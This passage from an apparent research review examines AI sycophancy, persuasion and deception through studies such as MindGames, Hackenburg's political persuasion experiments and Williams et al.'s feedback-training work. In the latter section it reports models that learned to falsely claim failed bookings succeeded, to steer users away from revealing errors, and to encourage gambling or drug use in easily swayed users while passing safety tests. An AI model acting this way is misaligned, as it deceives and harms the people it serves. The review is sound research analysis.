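| Model | Sycophantic with no context | Synthetic conversations | Real conversations | Memory profile |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
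| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +9 | +12 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | Not reported as an increase | +2 | +33 |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 73% | +5 | +4 | +16 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +15 | +25 | No significant change |
| GPT-5.1 | 41% | Not reported as an increase | No significant change | No significant change |

The memory profiles had the largest effects, but they contained less information about the students than the conversations they came from. They also came with an instruction to personalise the reply, which Jain and colleagues think may matter more than the information. In three models, conversations that revealed nothing about the user also increased agreement.

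The students rated how accurately Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1 Mini had described their personalities, and these ratings didn't predict how much more the models agreed with them. If agreement came from a detailed user model, a more accurate one should have made a difference. Accuracy did matter for political explanations, since a model has to know someone's views to match them but can tell anyone that they did nothing wrong. Students' conversations alone didn't bring the explanations closer to the students' views, but the explanations did move closer when the model could infer those views accurately.

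Kelley and Riedl (2026), in *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence*, used invented users to control exactly what information the models had. They gave nine models random descriptions of a person, with details such as age, education and personality, and had another model compare the replies with replies written without a description. If the descriptions made no difference, each kind of reply would win half the comparisons.

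Replies written with a description of the user were more emotionally validating than those written without one 66 percent of the time on requests for advice, and 64 percent on Reddit moral dilemmas. But on requests for advice, they were more accepting of the user's framing of the problem only 27 percent of the time. The descriptions seem to have given models material for challenging users, for instance by tracing a problem to one of their traits. On the moral dilemmas, descriptions made no consistent difference to framing or blame.

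Debates had the opposite result. When a user disagreed with the model's argument, the reply written with a description was more open to the user's position 73 percent of the time. In a follow-up with one model, neutral text in place of the description had no effect, so the longer prompt alone wasn't the cause. Models were also more open towards invented people who seemed likely to prefer validation. This is some of the better evidence that models adjust how much they agree based on an estimate of the user.

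Over ten rounds of debate, the one model tested didn't abandon its position more often when given only a description, but it did when its opponent argued from personal experience. Personal experience may also make for a better argument, so this result doesn't show whether the model deferred to the person or updated on what they reported. On factual questions, descriptions didn't systematically increase sycophancy, as we would expect if factual sycophancy depends mainly on the claim.

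Models can infer traits like these without a written description, as Transluce's decoder showed. But more information about the user doesn't reliably make a model agree more. It tends to make replies warmer, and its effect on the claims in them depends on the task.

### Distorting beliefs without representing them

A chatbot doesn't need to know what someone believes to make them more certain of it. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates this with a simulated user who reasons perfectly from what she is told. For example, she might start out thinking there is a 50 percent chance that vaccines are safe. Each round of conversation has four steps.

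1. She voices an opinion, choosing each side with the probability she currently gives it.
2. The chatbot looks at two reports, each with a 60 percent chance of pointing towards the truth.
3. An impartial chatbot passes on one of them at random. A sycophantic one passes on, or invents, a report that supports the opinion she has just voiced.
4. She updates by Bayes' rule, taking the chatbot to be impartial.

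Each report multiplies her odds by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5, so she reaches 99 percent certainty once she has heard 12 more reports on one side than the other. The sycophantic chatbot has no plan to convince her and keeps no record of earlier rounds. But once she leans towards the false belief, she voices it more often and so hears more in its favour.

Chandra and colleagues ran 10,000 conversations of up to 100 rounds at each level of sycophancy. With an impartial chatbot, the user almost never became 99 percent certain of the false belief. This happened significantly more often when one reply in ten was sycophantic, and in half of conversations when every reply was. A chatbot that made up reports at random also misled the user, but less often, so agreement contributed to the damage, not just false information.

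Making the chatbot truthful reduced the problem but didn't eliminate it. When the user voices the false belief, at least one of the two real reports supports it 64 percent of the time (1 − 0.6²), and a truthful but sycophantic chatbot can choose that one. An impartial chatbot would pass on a misleading report only 40 percent of the time. Warning the user that the chatbot might be sycophantic helped much more, bringing the rate below about 2 percent, but even a user who knew exactly how the chatbot chose its replies remained vulnerable. Chandra and colleagues note that Eugene Torres and Allan Brooks, two real users who developed delusions during long chatbot conversations, both came to suspect that the chatbot was flattering them but kept spiralling.

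The simulated user hears about the question only from the chatbot, whereas most people can also ask a doctor or a friend. Real chatbots may well use more than the latest message. Cheng and colleagues gave models eight long transcripts from people seriously harmed by such conversations. As the conversations went on, GPT-4o and Gemini increasingly assumed that the user wanted support or validation, but Llama-3.3-70B did not. The simulation shows that a delusional spiral can happen without a user model, but a user model could still make a spiral worse.

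In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, Batista and Griffiths (2026) tested how agreement affects real people. Their 557 participants worked with AI agents on a version of a puzzle by the psychologist Peter Wason. In the original, people are told that 2, 4, 6 fits a hidden rule and try to discover the rule from further examples. Someone who guesses "numbers that go up by two" and sees only examples such as 8, 10, 12 will grow more confident, even if the real rule is "any increasing numbers". An ordinary chatbot hindered people from discovering the rule and inflated their confidence about as much as one instructed to be sycophantic. People discovered the rule about five times as often when the examples came from the true rule regardless of their guesses.

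## Whether persuasion depends on modelling the listener

An agreeable chatbot can strengthen people's beliefs without keeping track of what they believe, but changing someone's mind seems harder. Suppose someone sets up a chatbot to convince the teacher that astronauts can't see the Great Wall. If she believes they can because the wall is so long, the chatbot should point out how narrow it is. If she believes it because a textbook says so, the chatbot should offer a better source, such as an astronaut who looked for the wall. A chatbot that found out her reason could pick the right argument, but one that gave her both arguments without asking might do just as well.

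Success alone therefore doesn't show that a persuader has modelled the listener. Moore and colleagues tried to distinguish persuaders who do this from those who don't with a game called MindGames, in which a persuader who ignores what the listener knows and wants nearly always loses. They then replaced the game's strictly rational listener with people.

### A game about what to reveal

The persuader and the listener discuss three policy proposals. Each proposal would raise, lower or not affect each of three things, which makes nine facts. The persuader knows all nine and wins if the listener ends up choosing a particular proposal. The listener lacks four of the facts and at first prefers the proposal that looks best given the other five.

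In one scenario, a school is deciding whether to remove meat from its lunch menu. The payoffs below are made up but follow the study's rules. The persuader wants the listener to choose A, and the listener values all three things equally. Asterisks mark the facts the listener doesn't know at the start.

| Proposal | Animal welfare | Student choice | School budget | Listener's score at the start | After two well-chosen facts | With all the facts |
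| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | +1* | 0 | 0 | 0 | **1** | 1 |
| B | +1* | +1* | 0 | 0 | 0 | **2** |
| C | 0 | +1 | −1* | **1** | 0 | 0 |

The listener starts out preferring C. To win, the persuader must reveal that A improves animal welfare and that C hurts the budget. If it reveals only the fact about A, A and C are tied, and the rational listener keeps its earlier choice. Revealing everything also fails, because the listener then prefers B. Which facts to reveal also depends on the listener's values. If this listener disliked animal welfare, the fact about A would count against A.

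A persuader who reveals facts at random will rarely win. Suppose the persuader names *n* of the nine facts at random, possibly repeating some. The probability of naming both of the necessary facts and neither of the harmful ones is

*P* = (7/9)ⁿ × [1 − 2(6/7)ⁿ + (5/7)ⁿ].

The first factor is the chance of avoiding the two harmful facts, and the bracketed term is the chance of then including both necessary ones. *P* is highest when *n* is 6, at only 7.5 percent.

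In one version of the game, the persuader can see what the listener knows and values, and could win with a single message. In the other, this information is hidden and the persuader has to ask for it. The hidden version tests planning theory of mind, because the persuader has to recognise that the listener may know and want different things than it does, find out what those are, and work out how each disclosure would affect the listener.

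### Three kinds of listener

The rational listener was a bot that answered questions truthfully, volunteered no information, accepted every fact it was told and ignored all other appeals. In another experiment, people played the listener. They were assigned values and earned a bonus for choosing well by those values. In the last experiment, people chose according to their own values, which Moore and colleagues had estimated from a survey. The table shows how often the persuader won.

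| Listener | Persuader | Listener's knowledge and values hidden | Shown |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rational bot | o3 | 6% | 65% |
| Rational bot | People | 29% | 22% |
| People with assigned values | o3 | 51% | 66% |
| People with assigned values | People | 34% | 35% |
| People with their own values | o3 | 43% | 94% |
| People with their own values | People | 37% | 54% |

o3 was far better than people at working out what to reveal to the bot when it knew the bot's knowledge and values. But when it had to find these out, it revealed too much. It disclosed 5.3 facts and asked 4.7 questions per game on average, while people disclosed 2.5 and asked 6.1.

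When o3 tried to persuade people with assigned values and couldn't see what they knew or valued, it won about half of its games while asking an average of only 0.4 questions per game. It won 51 percent of these games and human persuaders won 34 percent, but the difference is not statistically significant. The safer conclusion is that o3 did no worse than human persuaders in these games, and clearly better than them when it could see the listener's knowledge and values.

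Moore and colleagues also worked out how the bot would have responded to the messages that people received. In the hidden games with assigned values, o3's messages and the human persuaders' messages would each have persuaded the bot 2 percent of the time. The human persuaders' result may be the best evidence in the study that persuasion can succeed without planning theory of mind, because it doesn't depend on what o3 lacks. Their results against the bot show that people can plan around a listener's beliefs when the game requires it, but with human listeners they mostly persuaded by other means.

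The conversations give some idea of what those means were. Persuaders learned from the game only whether each proposal would raise or lower something, but o3 added details of its own. When a listener asked how an ocean-energy proposal would help marine life, o3 answered that the turbine frames would act as artificial reefs and that 2 percent of revenue would pay for restoring kelp and coral. The listener eventually chose the proposal. In other conversations, persuaders seem to have changed what listeners cared about, which they could not do with the bot.

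The amount o3 wrote is a less likely explanation. With assigned values, its messages were about three times as long as people's, but longer messages tended to be less successful, and the number of facts disclosed made no clear difference. But the count of facts includes only the game's nine, so it leaves out details such as the artificial reefs.

### How far the result can be trusted

The claim that o3 lacks planning theory of mind rests on the hidden games against the bot, which is an unusual conversation partner because people usually volunteer what matters to them. When one human listener said that the health of the oceans mattered most, o3 immediately argued for its proposal on those grounds. A model trained on human conversation may rarely have needed to ask what a listener thinks, so its weakness could be in drawing out that information rather than in using it.

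Moore and colleagues reply that this can't be the whole explanation, because if o3 had turned what people volunteered into well-chosen disclosures, the same messages would also have convinced the bot. That is a good reply, but the bot's rule for ties complicates it. In the school example, a person who learns only that A improves animal welfare has no reason to prefer C to A, and may switch to A to be agreeable, which the bot would never do. In the games with assigned values, people's final choices differed from the bot's 39 percent of the time. About half of these choices were just as good for the listener as the bot's, and nearly all the rest were better, so the persuaders were not generally talking people into bad choices.

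A fairer test would use a listener who talks like a person but whose beliefs the experimenter controls. *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (2026) describes a simulated listener of this kind, which breaks each of the persuader's messages into separate claims, updates a network of beliefs by Bayes' rule, and puts its new position into words.

Another objection is that the hidden game is hard because there is a lot to keep track of, up to 17 pieces of information. *Do Large Language Models Have a Planning Theory of Mind?* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2025), which introduced the game, tested this with o1-preview, an earlier OpenAI model. The model won 78 percent of games when it was shown the listener's mental states and about 20 percent when they were hidden. When it chose its moves from a fixed menu, which included asking what the listener knew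 and wanted, it won 80 percent of hidden games. It won 60 percent after seeing an example of a successful game. Each figure comes from only 20 games, but the improvement is too large to be a fluke.

So o1-preview could carry out the whole plan, and its main failure was not asking questions when it had no menu or example. Moore and colleagues count knowing what to ask as an essential part of theory of mind, reasonably, since a persuader has no reason to ask unless the listener might know or want something different. But a model that succeeds with a menu already has much of the ability and isn't using it, much as GPT-4.1 played the inspection game well only when it had to predict the employer's choice. This is unlikely to hold for every model, since models that don't reason before answering asked more questions when prompted and still didn't win more often.

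In the experiments with people, Moore and colleagues discarded games in which the listener's initial choice wasn't the best one given the listener's values. This removed 182 of 413 games with assigned values and 224 of 422 with people's own values. Other games were never finished. The 94 percent in the table comes from only 18 games.

When the discarded games are included, there is no longer clear evidence that seeing what listeners knew and valued helped o3 in the games that used people's own values. But o3's lead over human persuaders in the hidden games becomes statistically significant. Some listeners in the discarded games may have favoured the persuader's proposal from the start, though this should have helped human persuaders as much as o3.

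Finally, o3 is now an old model, dating from April 2025. It did no better than o1-preview in the hidden games, so one generation of progress didn't fix the problem, but later generations may have. In *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation*, GPT-5 successfully planted beliefs in other agents, which suggests some progress, although it did so by acting in a simulated environment rather than by talking. If a current model won the hidden game, Moore and colleagues' claim about what language models lack would be out of date, but their finding that people can be persuaded without planning theory of mind would still stand.

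### Does knowing more about the listener help?

That finding leaves open whether modelling the listener gives a persuader an advantage. If it does, giving a chatbot information about someone should make it more persuasive.

Some well-known studies suggest that persuasion does depend on modelling the listener. Akbulut and colleagues cite 2024 work by Sandra Matz and others, in which messages that an AI system tailored to people's psychological profiles were more persuasive than untailored ones. Francesco Salvi and others had people debate either GPT-4 or another person. When GPT-4 had demographic information about its opponent, it was more persuasive than a person in about two-thirds of trials, according to *LLM-Generated Ads* (2025). Because that figure compares GPT-4 with a person, it doesn't by itself show how much the demographic information helped.

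Other results are mixed. In *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026), personalised appeals for charity raised more money than generic ones in one study but not in another. Appeals personalised for the wrong kind of person did worst in both, so misjudging the listener may be worse for a persuader than knowing nothing about them. Results also depend on what researchers measure. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) reviews experiments in which changing a chatbot's emotional language and personality affected how much people trusted it but had no consistent effect on what they donated.

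*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports by far the largest test. Almost 77,000 British adults discussed one of 707 political issues with one of 19 models instructed to persuade them of a particular position. Participants rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. The effects below are in points on that scale.

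| Change to the persuader | Added effect |
| --- | --- |
| Personal information about the listener | +0.43 |
| Ten times as much computing power used in training | +1.59 |
| Instruction to use facts and evidence, compared with "be as persuasive as you can" | +2.29 |
| Choosing each reply with a model trained to predict belief change (open models) | +2.32 |

The researchers tried three kinds of personalisation, and none added as much as a point. One went beyond a demographic profile and gave the model the listener's initial rating and their explanation of it. If knowing why someone holds a belief helps a model persuade them, this kind should have worked well.

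Instead, the models were most persuasive when they made many checkable claims. A March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 of these claims per conversation when told to use facts and evidence, and fewer than 10 under other instructions. Across the different instructions, each additional claim was associated with 0.3 more points of persuasion. The number of claims accounted for 44 percent of the variation in persuasiveness across all conditions.

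When that GPT-4o was told to use facts, only 62 percent of its claims were accurate, compared with 78 percent otherwise. The errors don't seem to have persuaded people, since telling a Llama model to make things up didn't make it more persuasive.

Two of the other strategies Hackenburg and colleagues tested depend on the listener much more than reciting facts does. Moral reframing means arguing from the listener's own moral values, and deep canvassing means drawing out the listener's views and experiences before trying to change their mind. Both did worse than simply telling the model to be persuasive. Either these strategies don't suit political arguments with a chatbot, or the models carried them out badly. The second explanation is plausible because Moore and colleagues found that o3 was poor at drawing people out.

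### What the small effect of personalisation leaves open

This study measured the effect of personalisation by comparing a model that received personal information in advance with one that didn't. But both could learn about the listener during the conversation, which lasted seven turns on average. People arguing about immigration or housing tend to say what they think and why, and Transluce's decoder showed that models infer much from such remarks. A small benefit from extra information may therefore mean that listener modelling doesn't matter, or that the models had already learned most of what they needed from the conversation.

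Some evidence fits the second reading. Hackenburg and colleagues found that talking with GPT-4o was 41 percent more persuasive than reading a 200-word message it had written. For GPT-4.5, the advantage was 52 percent. *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (2025) used a small Llama model as the listener. On a seven-point scale, no persuader gained more than 0.23 points on average from a single message, but DeepSeek-R1 gained 1.27 over three rounds. A conversation lets the persuader respond to objections, but it also gives the persuader room for more arguments and holds the listener's attention for longer. These comparisons therefore can't show how much of the advantage comes from adapting to the listener rather than from saying more.

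For the last row of the table, Hackenburg and colleagues trained a version of GPT-4o on 56,283 conversations to predict how much a reply would change the listener's belief, given everything said so far. At each turn, the persuader drafted at least 12 replies and sent the one predicted to change the listener's belief most. In open models, this increased persuasion by more than five times as much as personalisation did, but the gain was only about 0.6 points in models that companies had already trained extensively.

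A predictor of how a listener will react may model that listener, or it may have learned which replies work on almost anyone, such as those with more facts. The replies it chose contained 1.15 more claims per conversation, which at 0.3 points per claim would explain about 0.35 of the 2.32 points. The rest could come from better general arguments or from a better fit with the listener. Researchers could test this by giving the predictor another listener's side of the conversation and seeing whether its choices became less persuasive.

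### Training a persuader to model its opponent

Han, Liu and You (2025), in *ToMAP*, gave a persuader an explicit model of its listener. The method has three steps.

1. The persuader lists objections to the claim it is arguing for.
2. A separate classifier reads the conversation and estimates how strongly the listener agrees with each objection, on a five-point scale.
3. The persuader receives the objections and the estimates, and writes its next argument.

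The listeners were other language models. Han and colleagues measured their opinion by asking for agreement from 0 to 4 with both the claim and its opposite, because models sometimes agree with both. If *s* is the agreement with the claim and *s*′ the agreement with its opposite, the listener's score is

*S* = 0.5 + (*s* − *s*′)/8.

A listener that answers 3 and 1 scores 0.75, and one that answers 2 and 2 scores 0.5. The persuader learned by trial and error, and its reward was the increase in this score divided by the largest increase possible. For example, moving a listener from 0.5 to 0.75 gives a reward of 0.25/0.5, or 0.5.

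GPT-4o shifted listeners' opinions by an average of 12.5 points out of 100. The better of the two trained persuaders, which had 3 billion parameters each, nearly doubled that. But the training itself explains much of the difference, so the relevant comparison is with persuaders that had the same kind of training without the information about the listener.

| Persuader | Before training | Trained without a listener model | Trained with one |
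| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 11.8 | 14.6 | 17.5 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 12.4 | 21.8 | 24.4 |

The listener model added between two and three points for each persuader. Training without the listener model had already added more than nine points for the Llama persuader. The benefit also varied with the listener. With Llama-3.1-8B as the listener, the Qwen persuader did slightly worse with the listener model (11.3) than without it (12.9).

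This is good evidence that tracking which objections a listener still accepts can make a persuader more effective. It is weaker evidence that ordinary chatbots persuade this way. The untrained models couldn't use the information effectively, and Han and colleagues added the classifier because prompting a model to estimate the listener's attitudes worked too poorly to rely on. Language models may also respond to arguments differently from people. Han and colleagues found that models and people largely agreed about which arguments were persuasive, but that doesn't show that the same arguments would change their minds.

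### Predicting how far people will move

If models represent what a listener believes, they should be able to predict how a conversation will change those beliefs. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues, 2026) tested this with PUPPET, a collection of conversations in which 1,035 people in the United States and Britain asked GPT-4o for everyday advice, such as whether to start investing. In most conversations, the model had a hidden aim that could harm or benefit the user, for instance to get them to invest more money even at high risk. Some versions of the model also had a profile of the user.

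People rated a related statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, and their ratings moved by an average of 15.7 points, up or down. Four models then predicted each person's final rating from the conversation and the initial rating, both with and without a profile of the person's background, personality, moral values and goals.

| Predicting model | Correlation with actual change, without profile | With profile | Average error in points, without profile | With profile |
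| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 0.46 | 0.45 | 14.3 | 14.3 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.44 | 0.43 | 16.6 | 15.9 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.41 | 0.41 | 15.9 | 15.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 0.38 | 0.42 | 15.6 | 15.3 |

The correlations are well above chance, and much higher than those of earlier automated tests for manipulative language, nearly all of which were close to zero. But the errors are large. Predicting that nobody would change their mind would have given an average error of 15.7 points, and only GPT-4o clearly did better. Some of the correlation may also come from the initial rating. A person who starts at 5 out of 100 has much more room to move up than down, and a model can use this without understanding anything about the conversation.

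The profiles helped DeepSeek and made little difference to the correlations for the other three. This agrees with Hackenburg and colleagues' result that personal information adds little. Both results are limited, though, because the conversation may already have revealed what mattered about the person.

Predicting from a finished transcript is also easier than persuading, because the predicting model sees how the person responded to each argument, while a persuader has to choose an argument before seeing the response. To plan, a persuader would need to compare the likely effects of several replies, as Hackenburg and colleagues' trained predictor did. Shen and colleagues' results suggest that models without such training could make these comparisons only roughly.

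### An experiment that could decide the matter

These studies change what a persuader knows about the listener or give it an external model of the listener. None removes whatever model of the listener the persuader already has. The most direct test would be to disable that internal model in the network and measure persuasion again.

*How Do LLMs Persuade?* (2025) trained probes to read the listener's personality, the persuader's rhetorical strategy and whether the persuasion was succeeding at each turn. The probes only read this information without changing it, and personality is not the same as belief. The next step would be to find what an open model represents about a listener's beliefs and remove it, while checking that the model still writes as well and offers as many facts as before.

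MindGames could show whether the removal had worked. A capable model that is shown the listener's knowledge and values wins by using them, so after a successful removal it should start to lose. The model would then try to persuade ordinary people about real issues. If it did as well as before, its persuasiveness would not depend on modelling the listener. If it did worse, and removing a random part of the network of the same size made no difference, its persuasiveness would depend on that modelling. Moore and colleagues expect tailored arguments to matter most with listeners who think carefully about what they hear, so the experiment should include some who have a strong reason to do so.

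The main difficulty is that models seem to retrieve a user's beliefs from the user's own words when needed. Removing a representation of those beliefs at one point in the network may have little effect if the model can retrieve them again later. Researchers would also have to prevent this later retrieval while leaving the model able to follow the conversation. Kamdar's failed attempts to steer a model's record of a user's belief suggest that the tools for this aren't ready.

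A simpler experiment would also work on closed models. Researchers could interview people who hold the same opinion for different reasons, and have a chatbot write each person an argument addressing their reasons. Half would read their own argument, and half would read one written for someone else. Both groups' arguments would be equally long and well written, with the same number of facts, so any difference in persuasion should come from how well the argument fits the reader's reasons. The arguments would have to leave out personal details, since people may resist a message that is obviously meant for someone else.

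## Whether models deceive and manipulate by planning what people will believe

Deception looks more closely tied to theory of mind than persuasion in general. A deceiver seems to need a more definite idea of what the listener will end up believing than an honest persuader, who can give good reasons and let listeners draw their own conclusions. If someone sets up a chatbot to sell the teacher a poster of the Great Wall as "the view from orbit", the sale may depend on her continuing to believe something false.

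### The argument

Wimmer and Perner made this connection in their 1983 false-belief study. As Keller and Eisenmann summarise it, deceptive action indicates theory of mind because the deceiver has to treat the other person's wrong belief as a step in a plan. Applied to language models, the argument runs:

1. To deceive someone is to aim at their holding a false belief.
2. A system can aim at a belief only if it represents that belief.
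3. So a model that deceives people must represent their beliefs.
4. So a model that gets better at representing beliefs will get better at deceiving.

Step 4 doesn't follow from the other steps. A deceiver may need a rough idea of what the victim believes but gain little from a more detailed one. Also, a model that is able to deceive may not be inclined to.

Premise 1 depends on what counts as deception. In *AVCORP*, Saad, Zhang and colleagues (2026) define it as intentionally leading someone to form or keep a belief that the deceiver thinks is false, in order to advance the deceiver's own goal. They conclude that a deceiver models the target's beliefs. *AI Deception* (2025), a large survey, doesn't require intention. It counts a message as deceptive if the receiver forms a belief that conflicts with the sender's own, acts reasonably on that belief, and thereby benefits or could benefit the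 sender. This approach comes from the study of animals such as the hoverfly, which benefits from looking like a wasp even though it has no idea what a bird believes.

Premise 2 is plausible if deception requires intention, but then a false statement alone doesn't show that a model has deceived anyone. If deception requires only certain effects, researchers can identify it from outside the model, but premise 2 no longer applies. The argument is most persuasive when people mix the two definitions, using effects to count cases of deception and then drawing conclusions about what the model represents.

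A chatbot that sycophantically agrees with the teacher's false claim about the wall isn't aiming to produce a false belief if it has come to represent the claim as true. But if it still represents the claim as false and agrees only because agreement has earned good ratings, it may meet the survey's definition, even if it doesn't represent what she believes.

A true but selective answer is harder to classify. The poster-selling chatbot could truthfully say that an astronaut has photographed the wall from the space station, and leave out that he used a telephoto lens. A chatbot might choose this fact because it supports her belief, or simply because it favours the poster. The simulated chatbot that misled its user with only true reports kept no record of what she believed. To tell the two apart, a researcher would have to check whether the chatbot chooses different facts depending on what the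 listener already thinks.

The hardest case for premise 2 is a trick that a model learns because training rewards it. For example, training might reward whatever sentence leaves users wrongly satisfied. The users' false belief would then explain why the model learned to produce the sentence, even though nothing in the model represents that belief.

### Tricks learned from user ratings

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) produced such tricks by training Llama-3-8B-Instruct to please simulated users. Other language models played the users and rated each reply from 1 to 10. The researchers trained the model on the best-rated sixteenth of the conversations as good examples and the worst-rated sixteenth as bad ones, then repeated the process several times.

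In one setting, the chatbot tries to book something for the user, such as a flight, but the booking tool returns an error that the user can't see. Users tended to give poor ratings when they heard about the error, and the chatbot learned to say that the booking had succeeded. It only had to learn that "your flight is booked" gets better ratings than "there was an error".

The researchers then had GPT-4o-mini remove conversations it judged harmful from the training data. The chatbot no longer learned to lie about bookings, but it learned to avoid mentioning the error by talking people out of booking, for instance by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. This is harder to detect than lying.

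In a therapy setting, users described a temptation such as gambling or drugs, and the chatbot saw a short profile of each user. Some users were "gameable", meaning they gave high ratings to replies that encouraged them to give in. Their profiles suggested that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, while the other users' profiles suggested independence. Even when only 2 percent of users were gameable, the model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in them and to behave properly with everyone else. It scored no differently from the original model on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity.

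A model can learn by association to target a type of person, without working out who is easy to fool. In another version of the experiment, the profiles differed only in the user's favourite colour. Gameable users liked red (one wore a lucky red armband at matches) and the others liked blue. The model learned to exploit the users who liked red, even though liking red doesn't indicate what someone believes or how easily they can be misled. It learned this faster than when the profiles had described people as gullible. Williams and colleagues suggest that the word "gullible" may have slowed learning by making a safety-trained model more careful.

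In another version, gameable users and other users opened the conversation identically and differed only in what they said next. The trained model gave harmful replies to 75 percent of gameable users and 20 percent of the others. It evidently used something in the conversation to distinguish them, but it made many mistakes.

How costly such mistakes are depends on how many users are gameable. Suppose that encouragement raises a gameable user's rating by 2 points and lowers anyone else's by 6. If *p* is the probability that this user is gameable, encouragement pays only when

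2*p* > 6(1 − *p*), or *p* > 0.75.

That means odds of at least 3 to 1. If half of all users are gameable, the odds start at 1 to 1, so a clue only needs to be three times as common among gameable users as among others. If 2 percent are gameable, the odds start at 1 to 49, and the clue must be 147 times as common. A written profile can be that informative, but a passing remark rarely is. In the versions without a telling profile, half the users were gameable. The experiments therefore show that a model can learn to exploit a rare group whose members are clearly marked, but not that it can pick out rare victims from subtle signs.

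The researchers also let a trained model write out its reasoning before it replied. It nearly always justified its harmful advice as good for the user, and it often justified deceiving people in the same way. The training had rewarded only the replies, and Williams and colleagues think the reasoning may be a justification for behaviour the model had already learned, rather than planning.

The same harmful behaviour emerged in Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters, but all the users were simulated. Nobody seems to have repeated the targeting experiment with real people, which would be expensive and ethically difficult. The closest evidence from real people that Williams and colleagues cite is a 2024 study by Wen and others, in which training on human ratings taught models to mislead the raters about factual and coding questions. However, a model usually has no information about individual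 raters, so the study is evidence that models can learn to mislead people, but not that they learn whom to target.

### Planting beliefs on instruction

Models can therefore mislead people without representing their beliefs, but they might also be able to do it by planning what people will believe. Thilo Hagendorff reported an early test of this in 2024. Keller and Eisenmann describe one of his scenarios, in which a burglar asks where something valuable is. Larger models such as GPT-4 could mislead the burglar. The scenario closely resembles the continuation of Wimmer and Perner's stories, in which a character sends a rival to the wrong place. Stories about misdirected thieves are also common, so a model could give the right answer without planning anything.

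Ben Slater and colleagues set a harder task in *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation*. The model can move objects, change their settings and send characters in and out of rooms. The characters do as they are told and notice whatever happens around them. Suppose Liam has to believe that the coffee machine is in the kitchen when it is really in the lobby. The model must:

1. put the machine in the kitchen
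2. send Liam into the kitchen, where he sees it
3. send Liam out
4. move the machine to the lobby while he is somewhere he can't see it.

If the model moves the machine before Liam leaves, the plan fails. Some goals concerned beliefs about beliefs, such as what Olivia thinks Liam thinks, and others combined two or three conditions that all had to be true at the end. Each of the 120 goals was set in five places, including a hospital and a wedding reception, making 600 tasks. Six models attempted all of them. Forty people who had passed two simple qualifying tasks each did 15 tasks in a click-and-drag version.

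The researchers also gave the models stories in which the goals had already been met, and asked what each character believed. To pass this version of a task, a model had to answer every question about the story correctly. The table covers the 440 tasks that involved a false belief.

| Model | Brought about the beliefs | Answered every question |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 | 80% | 77% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 48% | 81% |
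| Claude Opus 4.1 | 36% | 81% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 34% | 84% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | Under 1% | 10% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0% | 7% |

GPT-5 was the only model to beat the human group, which scored between GPT-5 and Sonnet 4.5. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best on the questions about beliefs but brought about the intended beliefs only a third of the time, so reporting beliefs and planning how to bring them about are different skills. GPT-5 succeeded at planning in 74 of the 102 tasks where it had got a question wrong. This suggests either that its planning doesn't depend on whatever it uses to answer questions, or that it handles the task better when it has to act.

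Every model, and the human group, succeeded more often at producing true beliefs than false ones. For Sonnet 4.5, the odds of success with a false belief were about a sixth of the odds with a true one. This gap offers little reassurance about safety, though Slater and colleagues call it a positive sign. A false belief takes more planning because the character has to miss something, so the gap would appear even in a model with no preference for honesty. The gap was also much smaller for GPT-5, the best planner.

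GPT-5 may not have needed a rich understanding of belief. Characters in this world believe what they last saw, so a model could deceive them using only the rule that people look for things where they last saw them. It could show them something, send them away and then change it. The newer models did about as well on goals about beliefs about beliefs as on goals about a single character's belief, which suggests that they didn't rely on the simplest version of this method. But Slater and colleagues say that they can't rule out shortcuts. They also note that the models' success varied more across settings than people's did, which may mean that the models relied more on the wording.

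The experiment measured only whether models could plant beliefs when asked. It gave them no reason of their own to do so and included no character who might become suspicious.

### Manipulating people

In a Google DeepMind study, Akbulut and colleagues had 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India consider a public policy, a choice between a safe and a risky investment fund, or a choice between two invented food supplements. About a third read cards that favoured one side. The others talked to Gemini 3 Pro, which had a hidden goal of winning them over to one side. The researchers instructed it to use manipulative techniques, such as appeals to fear or guilt, in half of these conversations, and not to deceive anyone or make things up in the rest.

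The table shows how many people changed sides, among those who had leaned against the position the cards or the model favoured.

| Topic | Model told to manipulate | Model given only the goal | Cards |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Public policy | 49% | 46% | 31% |
| Investment | 65% | 62% | 35% |
| Supplements | 55% | 41% | 46% |

Effects on behaviour were generally smaller. In the investment task, 62 percent of people who had talked to the manipulating model staked a small bonus on their chosen strategy, compared with 52 percent of those who had read cards. In the policy task, 15 percent of those who had talked to the model agreed to donate to a matching cause, compared with 12 percent of those who had read cards, a difference that could be due to chance.

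In the policy conversations, another language model checked every reply for eight manipulative techniques. It found at least one in 30.3 percent of replies when Gemini was told to manipulate and in 8.8 percent when Gemini was given only the goal, so Gemini sometimes used them without being told to. The instruction to manipulate more than tripled the share of replies containing a technique, but it made no significant difference to how many people changed their minds about a policy. The instruction did help in the supplement conversations, so how often a model uses these techniques doesn't reliably predict success or failure.

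People shifted less in conversations where the model appealed to fear or guilt, and more where it maligned an outside group or cast doubt on other sources of information. These are only correlations, and the model may have appealed to fear when someone was already resisting. The count of techniques is also rough, because the language model that checked for them was 95 percent accurate on clear examples but only 57 percent accurate on a set of difficult ones.

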